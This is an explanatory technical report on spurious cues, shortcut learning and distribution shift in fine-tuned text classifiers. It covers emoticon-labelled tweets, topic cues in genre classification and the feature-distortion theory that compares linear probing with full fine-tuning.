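# Distribution shift and spurious cues in language models fine-tuned on narrow text data

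## How a text classifier is built from a pretrained model, and what a spurious cue is

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative review, or toxic or harmless. Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a very large body of unlabelled text, then train it further on labelled examples. If those examples all come from one website, one topic or one team of annotators, they often contain regularities that have little to do with the task. For example, the negative reviews on one site may happen to be longer than the positive ones. A classifier can then score well on that site by relying on length, but fail on reviews from elsewhere. Researchers call such a regularity a spurious cue. They call a model's reliance on it shortcut learning, whether the model uses the cue instead of or alongside features relevant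 to the task.

### Two ways to train the classifier

Pretraining needs no labels. The training program hides a word, the model predicts it, and the program adjusts the model's weights to make the right word more probable. Predicting well over a large corpus takes information about grammar, topic, tone and much else, which the model's internal vectors come to encode. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) examines, were pretrained on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 119 languages and dialects.

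A developer who wants a classifier keeps nearly all of this. Write x for a text, g(x) for the vector that the pretrained model computes from it, and v for a second vector of the same length. The classifier is

f(x) = v · g(x),

where the dot means: multiply each number in g(x) by the matching number in v, and add up the products. A score above zero gives one label and a score below zero the other. With more than two labels, each has its own v and the highest score wins. The part that computes g is the encoder, and v is the head.

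Full fine-tuning trains both the encoder g and the head v. The encoder starts from its pretrained weights and the head usually starts from random numbers. Every training step then changes v and all the weights in g to lower the error on the labelled examples. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) still uses this method for models that process text as images.

A linear probe trains v alone. The developer runs each training text through the encoder once, stores the resulting vectors, and fits a linear classifier to them, typically by logistic regression. These vectors are called frozen features because the encoder's weights never change. Full fine-tuning also updates the encoder, starting from its pretrained weights. For the largest Qwen3 model in the probing study, which produces vectors of 4,096 numbers, a two-label probe trains about 4,096 weights, while full fine-tuning trains 8.19 billion. Training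 the encoder lets it adapt to the task, but can also damage features that were already useful. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) call this damage feature distortion in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them, so g can change only within limits. The formula also applies to a generative model fine-tuned to answer "X" or "Y". Its last layer has one vector for each possible word, and v is the difference between the vectors for "X" and "Y".

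Prompting a large model is now a viable alternative to fine-tuning, though usually a less accurate one. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, replaced the predictors in 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that answers typed questions about a text. Given only a prompt, Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on 4 of the 38 test sets where the original method had been trained on the paper's own labels. In 13 comparisons, LoRA fine-tuning of an open 27-billion-parameter model on 500 labelled examples closed a median 97% of the gap between the prompt and the published method.

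### What can change between training and use

Training data are a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y) of texts x and labels y. Distribution shift occurs when the texts a classifier is given in use, together with their correct labels, follow a different joint distribution. An in-distribution test uses new examples from the training source, and an out-of-distribution test uses examples from another source.

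In covariate shift, the texts change but the rule from text to label stays the same, as when a sentiment classifier trained on book reviews starts to receive tweets. Here p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses this term, as does most of the literature. In label shift, the label frequencies p(y) change but p(x | y) does not. For example, spam might make up half of a training set and a hundredth of a mailbox, with the spam itself looking the same in both. In concept shift, the rule itself changes, as when a platform redefines harassment and an identical post gets a new label.

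A change in how a cue relates to the label is harder to categorize. Suppose angry reviews were long last year and are short this year. Readers would still give any particular review the same label, so the relationship between the full text and the label has not changed. But p(y | length), which a length-based classifier relies on, is now the reverse of what it was in the training data.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate these effects with Bayes' theorem. They treat a text as a set of task features t, meaning properties that bear on the label by the definition of the task, plus an attribute a that may be a cue:

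p(y | x) = [p(t | y) / p(t)] × [p(a | y, t) / p(a | t)] × p(y)

The ratio in t is the evidence from the task features, which is assumed to be stable. The factor p(y) is the label frequency. The ratio in a is the attribute's contribution, and it equals 1 when the attribute is equally common under every label. In narrow data this ratio can be far from 1, and it may change in other data. Real datasets often shift in several of these ways at once.

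### Where cues come from

A spurious cue, then, is a property of the text that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means, and need not predict it elsewhere. Standard training has no means of telling cues from task features. It pools all the examples and looks for the f that minimises the average loss,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how wrong the score is for example i. Papers call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Any property that lowers the average gets weight, whatever its origin. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, distinguish the origins by cause: the label may shape the text, some hidden factor may shape both, or the way someone selected the examples may tie them together.

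Data from a single source often have a hidden factor. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, give the example of a review site where professional critics write formally and leave low ratings, while casual visitors write informally and leave high ones. The type of reviewer affects both style and rating, so style predicts the rating.

Collecting texts on a narrow topic, or filtering them, affects a model by selecting which examples it trains on. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) deliberately creates a spurious cue by filtering restaurant reviews, keeping positive reviews only if they mention ambiance and negative ones only if they do not. The filter doesn't change the reviews' text or labels, but a model trained on them predicts a positive review whenever "ambiance" appears.

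When a single group of annotators writes the examples, the label can affect the wording. For example, crowd workers asked to write a sentence that contradicts another often use words such as "never", so negation predicts contradiction.

A labelling rule is a less obvious case, because the labels are correct under that rule. In one of Šuppa and Kopčan's hate-speech test sets, the annotators gave the label "Incitement to Violence" to posts in favour of hate groups or of the supremacy of the writer's own group, which a reader would not guess from the label's name. Jev applied the label in its literal sense, to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. Of the 34 test sets on which Jev fell short, Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 to unstated conventions like this one. The attribution is tentative, since spelling out the conventions in the question raised Jev's score by only 2.5 points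 on average. Still, a fine-tuned classifier can learn such a convention from the examples. This makes it more accurate on that test set, but it will also apply the convention to data from annotators who never followed it.

Cues also differ in how easy they are to see. Zhou and colleagues sort them into occurrence, style and concept. An occurrence cue is the presence of a particular word, or of any word from a set of synonyms or a category such as city names. For example, "Spielberg" in a film review might predict praise. A style cue is a manner of writing, such as formal register or the habits of one author. A concept cue is a subject the text discusses, or an opinion about it. For example, a classifier meant to rate a beer's mouthfeel might instead use the reviewer's remarks on its aroma.

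Zhou and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy by planting cues of each kind and fine-tuning several models. In a set of short posts with emotion labels, they inserted the word "honestly" into a third of the amused posts, two thirds of the joyful ones, all of the excited ones and none of the neutral ones. BERT, a small model from 2018, scored 91.4% on test posts with the same pattern and 20.3% on posts with the pattern reversed. When the cue was a writing style, with posts rewritten in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway, accuracy fell from 73.7% to 18.7%. When aroma was the cue to a beer's rating, it fell from 91.2% to 69.5%. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models mostly lost less accuracy than BERT, but all of them lost some.

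Even when the encoder is frozen, a classifier can rely on a spurious cue, because the head can put weight on the cue if the frozen features encode it. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear head on frozen features from DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, in nine combinations of dataset and cue origin. When the cue's correlation with the label reversed, standard training scored between 6.9 and 58.1 points below a method designed to discard unstable cues.

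### A worked example

A hypothetical dataset contains 2,000 film reviews from one site, half of them positive. A task feature, such as whether words of praise outnumber words of blame, matches the label in 85% of the reviews. The cue, writing style, matches the label in 90%, because 900 of the 1,000 positive reviews are casual and 900 of the 1,000 negative reviews are formal. We assume that, among reviews with the same label, whether the task feature matches the label is independent of whether the cue does.

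On new reviews from the same site, a classifier that uses only the task feature is right 85% of the time, and one that uses only style is right 90% of the time. Both features indicate the right label in 76.5% of reviews and the wrong one in 1.5%. Only style is right in 13.5%, and only the task feature is right in 8.5%. Style is therefore more likely to be right when the two disagree, so combining them is no more accurate on this site than always following style. Bayes' theorem gives the same result. If praise outnumbers blame in a review, the probability that the review is positive is 0.85. If the review is also formal, this probability is multiplied by 0.10/0.22 and falls to 0.39, so the classifier predicts "negative".

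If formal and casual reviewers on a second site are equally generous, style agrees with the label half the time, and the style-only classifier is 50% accurate. If the relation reverses, so that style agrees with the label in only 10% of reviews, its accuracy is 10%. The classifier that counts praise and blame is 85% accurate in both cases, provided those words mean the same thing on both sites.

The example is a text version of Colored MNIST, an image test from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). In the training data, a handwritten digit's shape agreed with its label 75% of the time, and its colour agreed 80% or 90% of the time. The colours were then reversed for the test. A model trained in the standard way scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test. A model given the digits in grey scored 73.0% on the test.

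The usual check, testing the classifier on a randomly chosen part of the data held out from training, would not have caught this. A random split leaves the same mixture on both sides, so style also agrees with the label in about 90% of the held-out reviews. With 1,000 held-out reviews, that figure would vary by chance by roughly two points in either direction. The style-only classifier scores near 90 and its competitor near 85, so the developer chooses the style-only classifier on what looks like good evidence. More reviews from the same site would only strengthen that evidence. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". Shuffling destroys the record of how the data differ from source to source, which could expose the cue.

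Someone who already suspects that the classifier relies on style can learn more from the same 2,000 reviews. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divide examples into groups by label and cue, compute accuracy within each group, and report the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy.

| Group | Reviews | Correct, style only | Correct, task feature only |
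|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, casual | 900 | 900 | 765 |
| Positive, formal | 100 | 0 | 85 |
| Negative, casual | 100 | 0 | 85 |
| Negative, formal | 900 | 900 | 765 |

The style-only classifier has an average accuracy of 90% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The task-feature classifier has 85% on both measures. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, also use the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, which equals the accuracy on a test set with equally large groups. This mean is 50% for the style-only classifier and 85% for the task-feature classifier. Worst-group accuracy and the group mean can be calculated only if the cue has been identified and the data include some examples that go against it. If all the positive reviews had been casual and all the negative ones formal, two of the four groups would have been empty. The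 style-only classifier would then have scored 100% on this site, because no review would have gone against the style cue.

### How much reliance, and on what

Trained classifiers usually follow a cue only some of the time. Suppose that when style and the task feature disagree, the classifier follows style in a share s of the reviews. Its accuracy is then 85 + 5s percent on the original site and 85 − 75s percent on a site where the link between style and label is reversed. At s = 0.5, these accuracies are 87.5% and 47.5%, and worst-group accuracy is 42.5%. Following style can therefore add at most 5 points on the site where the developer tests the classifier, but it can subtract up to 75 on an untested site.

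How much a model relies on a cue depends partly on the data. When Zhou and colleagues made their planted cues less regular, the gap between results on the normal and reversed tests shrank in most cases. Reliance also depends on which text property serves as the cue and on the training method, so *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* gives each property a numerical strength, separately for fine-tuned models and for probes.

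Whether a cue is spurious depends on the classifier's purpose, as an example from the same write-up shows. If all the code in a training set is in Spanish and all the ordinary prose is in English, a model fine-tuned on it goes on to sort Spanish prose and English code by language. This is a failure if the developer wanted a code detector but correct if they wanted a language detector, even though the training labels are identical in both cases.

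The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) calls an attribute spurious when it does not predict the label. But a spurious cue does predict the label in the training data, so the definition makes sense only relative to some wider population that a person has in mind. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) examined what researchers object to when they call a correlation spurious. In 44% of the papers it reviewed, the objection was that the correlation would not generalise to new data, in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it was harmful, and in 18% that a human would not use it, with some papers raising more than one objection. A cue can be spurious by one of these criteria and not by another. For example, the annotators' private meaning of "Incitement to Violence" generalises well to further posts that the same annotators label, but it is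 irrelevant to a moderator who reads the label literally.

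## Training on one source or one topic: emoticon-labelled tweets and genre classifiers

Sentiment140 is a collection of tweets from 2009 that researchers use to train and test sentiment classifiers. Its training and test tweets come from different populations, so it is convenient for studying what a model learns from a single source.

Alec Go, Richa Bhayani and Lei Huang built the collection at Stanford without anyone reading the training tweets. According to *Twitter Sentiment Classification Using Distant Supervision*, necromuralist's notes on their project report, they queried Twitter every two minutes for tweets with a smiling or a frowning emoticon until they had 800,000 of each, and used the emoticon as the label. They then deleted the emoticons, because a classifier could otherwise have predicted the label from the emoticon alone. They also dropped retweets, duplicates and tweets with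 both emoticons.

The builders found the 359 test tweets by searching for subjects rather than emoticons, and people labelled the results by hand. The data is distributed with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, whose documentation lists a field for the search term, such as "lyx" for the tweet "Lyx is cool". The test tweets therefore all mention a subject the builders searched for, while the training tweets can be about anything but come only from people who added an emoticon.

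The labels also mean slightly different things, because an emoticon shows the mood the writer wanted to convey, while an annotator judges the words. Tsou, Vargas and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, give examples of training tweets that an annotator would probably have labelled differently. "Just another SARS is coming..." has a positive label because the writer added a smile, perhaps in sarcasm. Some tweets contain only a username once the emoticon is removed, so identical inputs can have opposite labels.

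### Looking for the shift in a model's features

Tsou and colleagues checked whether this difference shows up in the features of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, before any fine-tuning. They ran each tweet through the model, kept its vector from the final hidden layer, and applied principal component analysis to the vectors. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Plotted along these two directions, the emoticon tweets and the hand-labelled tweets fell in different regions, even though the analysis did not use information about which set each tweet came from.

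Of the five models in the study, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon clearly separated the two sets. RoBERTa-base (a more heavily trained relative of BERT) and a 1-billion-parameter Falcon did so only to a limited extent, and BERT-base did not. Larger models generally did better, but they also had different pretraining data, so the results don't show that size caused the difference.

If two sets of vectors have different distributions, the texts must differ too, because the encoder always maps the same text to the same vector. But sets that overlap on the plot may still differ along one of the hundreds of directions it leaves out, so BERT-base's overlap is no evidence that the tweets are alike.

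A visible gap also doesn't show what the difference consists of. Tsou and colleagues trained linear probes to tell the two sets apart, and the probes were 91.4% accurate on GPT-2's features and 86.9% accurate on the features of a GPT-2 with random weights. Much of the difference is probably something simple, such as vocabulary or length, that even an untrained network's features preserve.

A plot also has no false-alarm rate. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, developed a test that does. It pools n₁ reference texts with a set of new texts, n in total, finds each reference text's k nearest neighbours among the vectors, and counts how many of those neighbours are also reference texts. If both sets have the same distribution, the expected count is

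k · n₁(n₁ − 1) / (n − 1).

With 300 texts in each set and k = 1, the expected count without a shift is about 150. A count far above that indicates a shift, and a formula for the variance can be used to convert the excess into a p-value. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) instead trains a small classifier to tell two sets of texts apart and reports its AUROC on unseen texts, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random text from one set above a random text from the other. Both methods measure how distinguishable two sets are, but even a large difference may be unrelated to the labels.

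### What the GPT-2 comparison supports

Tsou and colleagues then fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on 20,000 emoticon tweets to see what it gains, and tested it on all 359 hand-labelled tweets. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on 300 hand-labelled tweets and tested it on the remaining 59, repeating this over 50 random splits. The table gives the average accuracy on hand-labelled tweets for these and several related experiments.

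| Training data | Method | Accuracy (%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 emoticon tweets | Full fine-tuning | 84.1 | 0.49 |
| 20,000 emoticon tweets | Probe on pretrained features | 78.7 | 0.75 |
| 300 hand-labelled tweets | Full fine-tuning | 83.7 | 0.81 |
| 300 hand-labelled tweets | Probe on pretrained features | 86.3 | 0.55 |
| 300 hand-labelled tweets | Probe on features fine-tuned on emoticon tweets | 84.7 | 1.17 |
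| 300 hand-labelled tweets | Probe on random-weight features | 57.8 | 1.05 |

Tsou and colleagues emphasise that the probe reached 86.3%, compared with 84.1% for full fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning at best did little to improve the pretrained features, and at worst made the model forget something useful, as Kumar and colleagues' account of feature distortion would predict.

But these two figures differ in training data as well as in method. When both methods were trained on the emoticon tweets, full fine-tuning scored 5.4 points higher than the probe, even though the test tweets came from a different population. When both were trained on the 300 hand-labelled tweets, the probe scored 2.6 points higher. Full fine-tuning reached 99.9% on those 300 tweets, a clear sign of overfitting. So neither method is better in general here, and a good part of the probe's success comes from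 suitable training examples, since switching from emoticon tweets to hand-labelled ones raised its accuracy by 7.6 points.

Testing whether fine-tuning damaged the features requires training the same probe on the same 300 tweets, once with the original features and once with the fine-tuned ones. The probe scores 86.3% with the original features and 84.7% with the fine-tuned ones. The 1.6-point difference has a standard error of √(0.55² + 1.17²), or about 1.3, so a 95% interval runs from roughly −0.9 to 4.1 points. Fine-tuning may have lowered the score by a few points or not at all.

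Even these standard errors are somewhat too small. They reflect variation between random splits, but every split draws on the same 359 tweets. With a fresh sample of 359, an accuracy near 86% would have a standard error of about 1.8 points from sampling alone. Tsou and colleagues also report a significant difference (p = 0.007) between the runs behind the 86.3% and those behind the 84.1%, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions and not just averages. Accuracy on 59 tweets varies more than accuracy on 359, so the test could detect that difference in spread even if the two methods were equally good.

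Surprisingly, the shift also did not lower the fine-tuned model's accuracy, which was 83.5% on held-out emoticon tweets and 84.1% on the hand-labelled ones. Tsou and colleagues suggest that the hand-labelled tweets are closer to GPT-2's pretraining text. Noisy emoticon labels could produce the same pattern, because a classifier that reads a sarcastic tweet correctly is marked wrong when the emoticon gives the wrong label. Training on emoticon tweets can also work well. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on all of them had already reached 89.3% on the test set, higher than any of the GPT-2 results.

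The paper's practical advice is better supported than its claim about forgetting. Tsou and colleagues recommend comparing a fine-tuned model with informative baselines such as a linear probe, because a comparison with chance or published scores may not show what the fine-tuning added. The 57.8% from random weights is similarly useful because it shows that the probe's accuracy depends on what GPT-2 learned in pretraining. They also argue convincingly that the 359 tweets do not measure how well a model has learned the emoticon task. However, the study doesn't identify any spurious cue, and it covers only one small test set and, for the accuracy comparison, one model, now seven years old.

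### Topic as a cue to genre

Research on genre classifiers starts from the suspicion that they rely on topic. A text's genre is its function and form. A news report, a review and a set of instructions can all be about the same camera, but in most collections each genre covers some topics more than others, so a classifier can guess the genre from the topic.

Roussinov and Sharoff (2023), in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, measured how genre classifiers perform when the topic changes. They combined six sources that each contain mostly one genre, including Amazon for reviews, Wikipedia for encyclopaedic articles and Stack Exchange for instructions, and used the source as the genre label. A separate topic model, trained on 2.3 million web pages from the .uk domain, scored every text on 25 topics such as sport, health and politics.

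For each topic they built two training sets of equal size, with the same number of texts from every genre. The on-topic set had the texts that scored highest on the topic, and the off-topic set had those that scored lowest. They fully fine-tuned BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on each set, then tested both versions on the same new on-topic texts, 300 per genre. The table shows average F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. The last column shows the results of a remedy described below.

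| Model | Training texts per genre | On-topic training | Off-topic training | Off-topic training plus synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 30 | 77.0 | 52.1 | 58.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 100 | 91.0 | 61.2 | 65.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1,000 | 94.9 | 78.8 | 81.7 |
| BERT-large | 30 | 79.5 | 49.9 | 55.2 |
| BERT-large | 100 | 84.9 | 55.6 | 58.8 |
| BERT-large | 1,000 | 85.1 | 68.8 | 71.9 |

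Off-topic training lowered average scores by 16 to 30 points. More data reduced the drop, but RoBERTa did only about as well with 1,000 off-topic texts per genre as with 30 on-topic ones. The drop also varied widely by topic. With 1,000 texts per genre, RoBERTa lost 2 points on geography and almost 34 on software.

Such a loss has two possible explanations. The classifier may have learned to associate software with instructions and football with news, and so misclassified a software review. It may instead have had too little training on software vocabulary to recognise a review on that topic. The design doesn't separate these explanations, because the off-topic set both lacks the test topic and has an uneven mix of topics across genres.

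The design also doesn't control for the source website. Every review comes from Amazon and every set of instructions from Stack Exchange, in both training and test data, so a classifier could label these texts correctly by recognising the website. Roussinov and Sharoff removed numbers and punctuation and used randomly placed excerpts of 1,000 characters to make this harder, but even the score of 94.9 may partly reflect recognition of the source.

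### Synthetic texts with controlled topics

If topic predicts genre in the training data, one remedy is to add texts that break the link. Roussinov and Sharoff fine-tuned a separate text generator for each genre, using T5-small, a small model that turns one text into another. From each off-topic training text they extracted the ten words most typical of its topics, and trained the generator to reconstruct the text from these keywords. The score of a word w in a document D was

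score(w, D) = Σᵢ Σₜ L(D, t) · L(w, t),

where i runs over the occurrences of w in D, t runs over the 25 topics, and L is the topic model's score for how strongly the document or the word belongs to topic t. A word therefore ranks high if it occurs often and is typical of the topics that dominate the document.

They then took keywords from on-topic texts, without looking at the genre labels, and gave the same keywords to all six generators. Keywords from a reggae review, for example, also produced an encyclopaedia entry, a forum question and an opinion piece about music. As a result, topic no longer predicts genre in the added texts. The method needs unlabelled texts on the new topic, or at least a list of suitable keywords.

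The gain was 3 to 6 points, which closed between a tenth and a quarter of the gap. Results varied widely by topic. With 30 texts per genre, RoBERTa's score on sport rose from 49.0 to 75.5. With 1,000 texts per genre, its score fell on 8 of the 25 topics, including business, where it dropped from 93.8 to 88.5. Roussinov and Sharoff found little improvement where a topic rarely occurs outside one genre, because the generators produced poor texts for the missing combinations of topic and genre.

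Control experiments suggest that the improvement came from the change of topic. Synthetic texts made from randomly chosen off-topic keywords brought no gain, and neither did texts from generators without topic control. Shuffling the genre labels of the synthetic texts also removed the benefit.

### The same gap in prompted models

Roussinov and Sharoff also tried ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They showed it five examples of each of two genres and asked it to classify another text, without fine-tuning. It was right 83% of the time when the examples shared the test text's topic and 42% of the time when they did not. With only 72 trials, 42% is compatible with guessing, which would give 50%.

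*Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina, 2024), a larger follow-up, found smaller but clear losses in that year's models. GPT-4o's score fell from 90.4% with on-topic examples to 68.8% with off-topic ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.4% to 75.6%. BERT, fine-tuned on the same few off-topic examples, scored 64.4%.

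Ambiguity in the task explains only a small part of GPT-4o's problem. The basic prompt never mentioned genre, and its examples could equally have illustrated a difference in topic, but telling GPT-4o to classify by genre raised its accuracy only to 70.0%. A longer prompt, which listed features such as tone, purpose and sentence structure and prohibited topical criteria, raised it to 76.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 82.0% with the longer prompt, close to its on-topic score. A model can thus partly correct for a cue once the prompt names it. These models are all at least two years old, and the size of the gap may be quite different in current ones.

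### Isolating topic and source since 2025

A later experiment comes closer to separating reliance on content from unfamiliarity with a topic. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, trained RoBERTa-large to tell Bible translations apart by style. Since every translation has the same passages, they could choose what share of the training passages the translations had in common, which they call α. At α = 0, each translation contributes different passages, so content predicts the translation. At α = 1, all translations contribute the same passages, so content predicts nothing.

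With two translations, a model trained at α = 0 was 94.9% accurate on new passages with the same link between content and translation. Its accuracy fell to 55.3%, close to chance, when the test used the same passages in both translations. A model trained at α = 1 scored 86.7% on that shared-passage test and 87.4% on the test where content was a usable cue. Its accuracy was nearly the same on both tests, but 7.5 points below the first model's where content was a cue. The style and praise-counting classifiers in the worked example differ in much the same way. Partial sharing also raised accuracy on the shared-passage test, to 65.4% after training at α = 0.2 and 81.8% at α = 0.6.

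Liu and colleagues also measured how well a probe could use the classifier's internal vectors to match different translations of the same passage. It succeeded more than 70% of the time after training at α = 0 and less than 10% at α = 1. Yet the share of variance along each principal component barely changed, and the first component always accounted for more than 94%. Inspecting features by their main directions of variation can therefore miss a drastic change in how much a classifier relies on a cue.

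Authorship attribution has a similar problem. Authors tend to return to their subjects, so topic is a spurious cue for a tool meant to recognise writing style. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) estimates how often a model can identify an author from the subject alone. Given the main text of 34 recent papers on language processing, Claude Opus 5.5 named one of the authors for 76%. Given only the title and abstract, and asked who works on the problem, it named one for 53%. Given five keywords, it named one for 12%. Synthetic data remain a common remedy. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) builds on StyleDistance, a model trained on synthetic texts to separate style from topic, but cautions that its author models may still encode some topic.

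The source of a text can be an even stronger cue than its topic. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) reports that in one collection of 34,737 news articles labelled for political leaning, about 97% of the labels match the publisher's rating. A classifier could therefore score about 97% on this collection by recognising the publisher and ignoring the article's argument. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) notes that the builders of many other collections gave each article its publisher's rating, so all the labels match.

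Fine-tuned models still often perform worse on data from sources they weren't trained on. *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (2026) fine-tuned BERT to sort exam questions by the kind of thinking they require. The model's F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 on new questions from the training dataset and on average 0.28 lower on other datasets. This comparison doesn't show whether the drop came from differences in subject matter, wording or how annotators applied the categories.

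Training mostly on one source does not always produce such a loss. *FrenchNews-7* (2026) trained classifiers to assign French news articles to editorial desks such as economics. *Le Monde* supplied 37.8% of the training articles, so the models could have learned its house style. One of them still reached an F1 of 0.798 on other publishers, and a check with a balanced mix of publishers gave no sign that it depended on *Le Monde*. Desks are largely defined by subject, so topic is a task feature here, and it carries over between newspapers. The classifier did poorly on the economics desk, finding only 52% of its articles. In a sample of 40, human readers who could not see the label agreed with the publisher 55% of the time, which suggests that newspapers draw the boundaries of that desk differently.

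## Why full fine-tuning can lose what pretraining learned

Tsou and colleagues could not tell whether fine-tuning on emoticon tweets had damaged GPT-2's features. Kumar and colleagues offer the main theory of how fine-tuning could cause such damage. They used a model simple enough to solve on paper to predict when full fine-tuning will do worse than a linear probe on data from a new source.

### What training changes in the encoder

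In the simplified model the encoder is a matrix B, so g(x) = Bx and the full model is

f(x) = v · Bx.

Here x is a long list of numbers describing the input, B turns it into a shorter list of features, and the head v weights those features. The model predicts a number y instead of a label, and training minimises the squared error. Kumar and colleagues assume that an ideal pair v\* and B\* gives the right y for every input, and that pretraining has produced a B close to B\*. The training inputs vary in only some directions, while inputs from the new source also vary in others.

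Write rᵢ = yᵢ − v · Bxᵢ for the error on training example i. The gradient of the squared error L with respect to B is

∂L/∂B = −2 Σ rᵢ v xᵢᵀ,

where v xᵢᵀ is the matrix of all products of a number in v with a number in xᵢ. Each training step therefore adds to B a multiple of v xᵢᵀ for every training input. Now take a direction u that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. Since (v xᵢᵀ)u = v(xᵢ · u) = 0, the step leaves Bu exactly as it was. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data and leaves the features of perpendicular inputs alone.

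The same head v multiplies the features of every input, whether or not fine-tuning changed those features. Fine-tuning adjusts v to fit the changed features of the training inputs, so v gives wrong results on inputs from elsewhere, whose features have not changed. A linear probe avoids this mismatch because it trains only v and leaves the feature extractor B fixed. If the pretrained features are good, a head that fits the training inputs also fits the others.

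Stopping training early does not help in this model. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with good enough pretrained features, the fine-tuned model's error on the new source stays above a positive bound throughout training. For the model to predict correctly on inputs perpendicular to the training data, the head v would have to come close to v\*. A head initialized at zero or at random values starts far from v\*, and gradient descent changes v and B together. By the time v came close to v\*, the features of the training inputs would also have changed, and the model's predictions for those inputs would be wrong.

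The bound depends on how far the starting head v₀ is from the ideal one, which the proof measures as

φ² = |(v₀ · v\*)² − (v\* · v\*)²|.

A larger φ raises the bound. Worse pretrained features lower it, and with bad enough features it no longer rules anything out.

### A worked example in two dimensions

The following example was calculated for this report and is not an experiment. A model scores how positive a review is from two inputs, the amount of praise for food (x₁) and the amount of praise for gadgets (x₂). The right score is x₁ + x₂, so the true weights are (1, 1). Pretraining has produced a single feature for praise in general, B = (0.707, 0.707), and the head v starts at 0. All the fine-tuning reviews are about restaurants, so x₂ is always 0 in them.

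| Stage | v | B | Combined weights vB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | (0.707, 0.707) | (0, 0) |
| Partway through fine-tuning | 0.5 | (0.866, 0.707) | (0.43, 0.35) |
| End of fine-tuning | 0.884 | (1.132, 0.707) | (1, 0.62) |
| Linear probe | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | (1, 1) |
| Fine-tuning from the probe's head | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | (1, 1) |

The probe needs v × 0.707 = 1, so v becomes 1.414 and the combined weights are (1, 1). The probe scores gadget reviews correctly although its training data contained none.

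Full fine-tuning changes v and the first number in B, while the second stays at 0.707. With very small training steps (gradient flow), v² and |B|² grow at the same rate, so v² − |B|² keeps its starting value of −1, and B₁² = v² + 0.5. Training ends when the food weight vB₁ equals 1, which gives v²(v² + 0.5) = 1 and v = 0.884. The gadget weight is then 0.884 × 0.707, or about 0.62. The model scores restaurant reviews perfectly but gives gadget praise less than two thirds of the correct weight.

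Stopping earlier would make this worse, because the gadget weight rises steadily towards 0.62 during training. The gadget weight would be right only if v were 1.414, but then B₁ would be 1.58 and the food weight 2.24.

The starting head makes a large difference. If v starts at 1, the gadget weight ends at 0.80. If v starts at 1.414, the probe's value, the training error is already zero, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing.

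The probe's advantage also depends on good features. If pretraining had produced B = (0.6, 0.8), the probe would end at (1, 1.33) and fine-tuning from v = 0 would end at (1, 0.73). Fine-tuning would be slightly closer to the truth, because its error partly cancels the error in the features.

### Ten tests on images

Given the last row of the table, a possible remedy is to train a probe and then start full fine-tuning from the probe's head. Kumar and colleagues call this LP-FT, for linear probing then fine-tuning. They compared it with the two standard methods on ten out-of-distribution image classification tests, and none of their experiments used text.

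| Accuracy (%) | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, average | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Out-of-distribution, average of ten tests | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings (DomainNet) | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Some species of an animal to others (Living-17) | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Satellite images of North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
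| CIFAR-10 to STL, a different image collection | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

Full fine-tuning was more accurate on five of the six training distributions, and the probe was more accurate on eight of the ten other tests. But most of the probe's average lead of 7 points came from DomainNet and two variants of ImageNet, where it was ahead by 18 to 24 points. On the remaining seven tests, its lead averaged 1.2 points.

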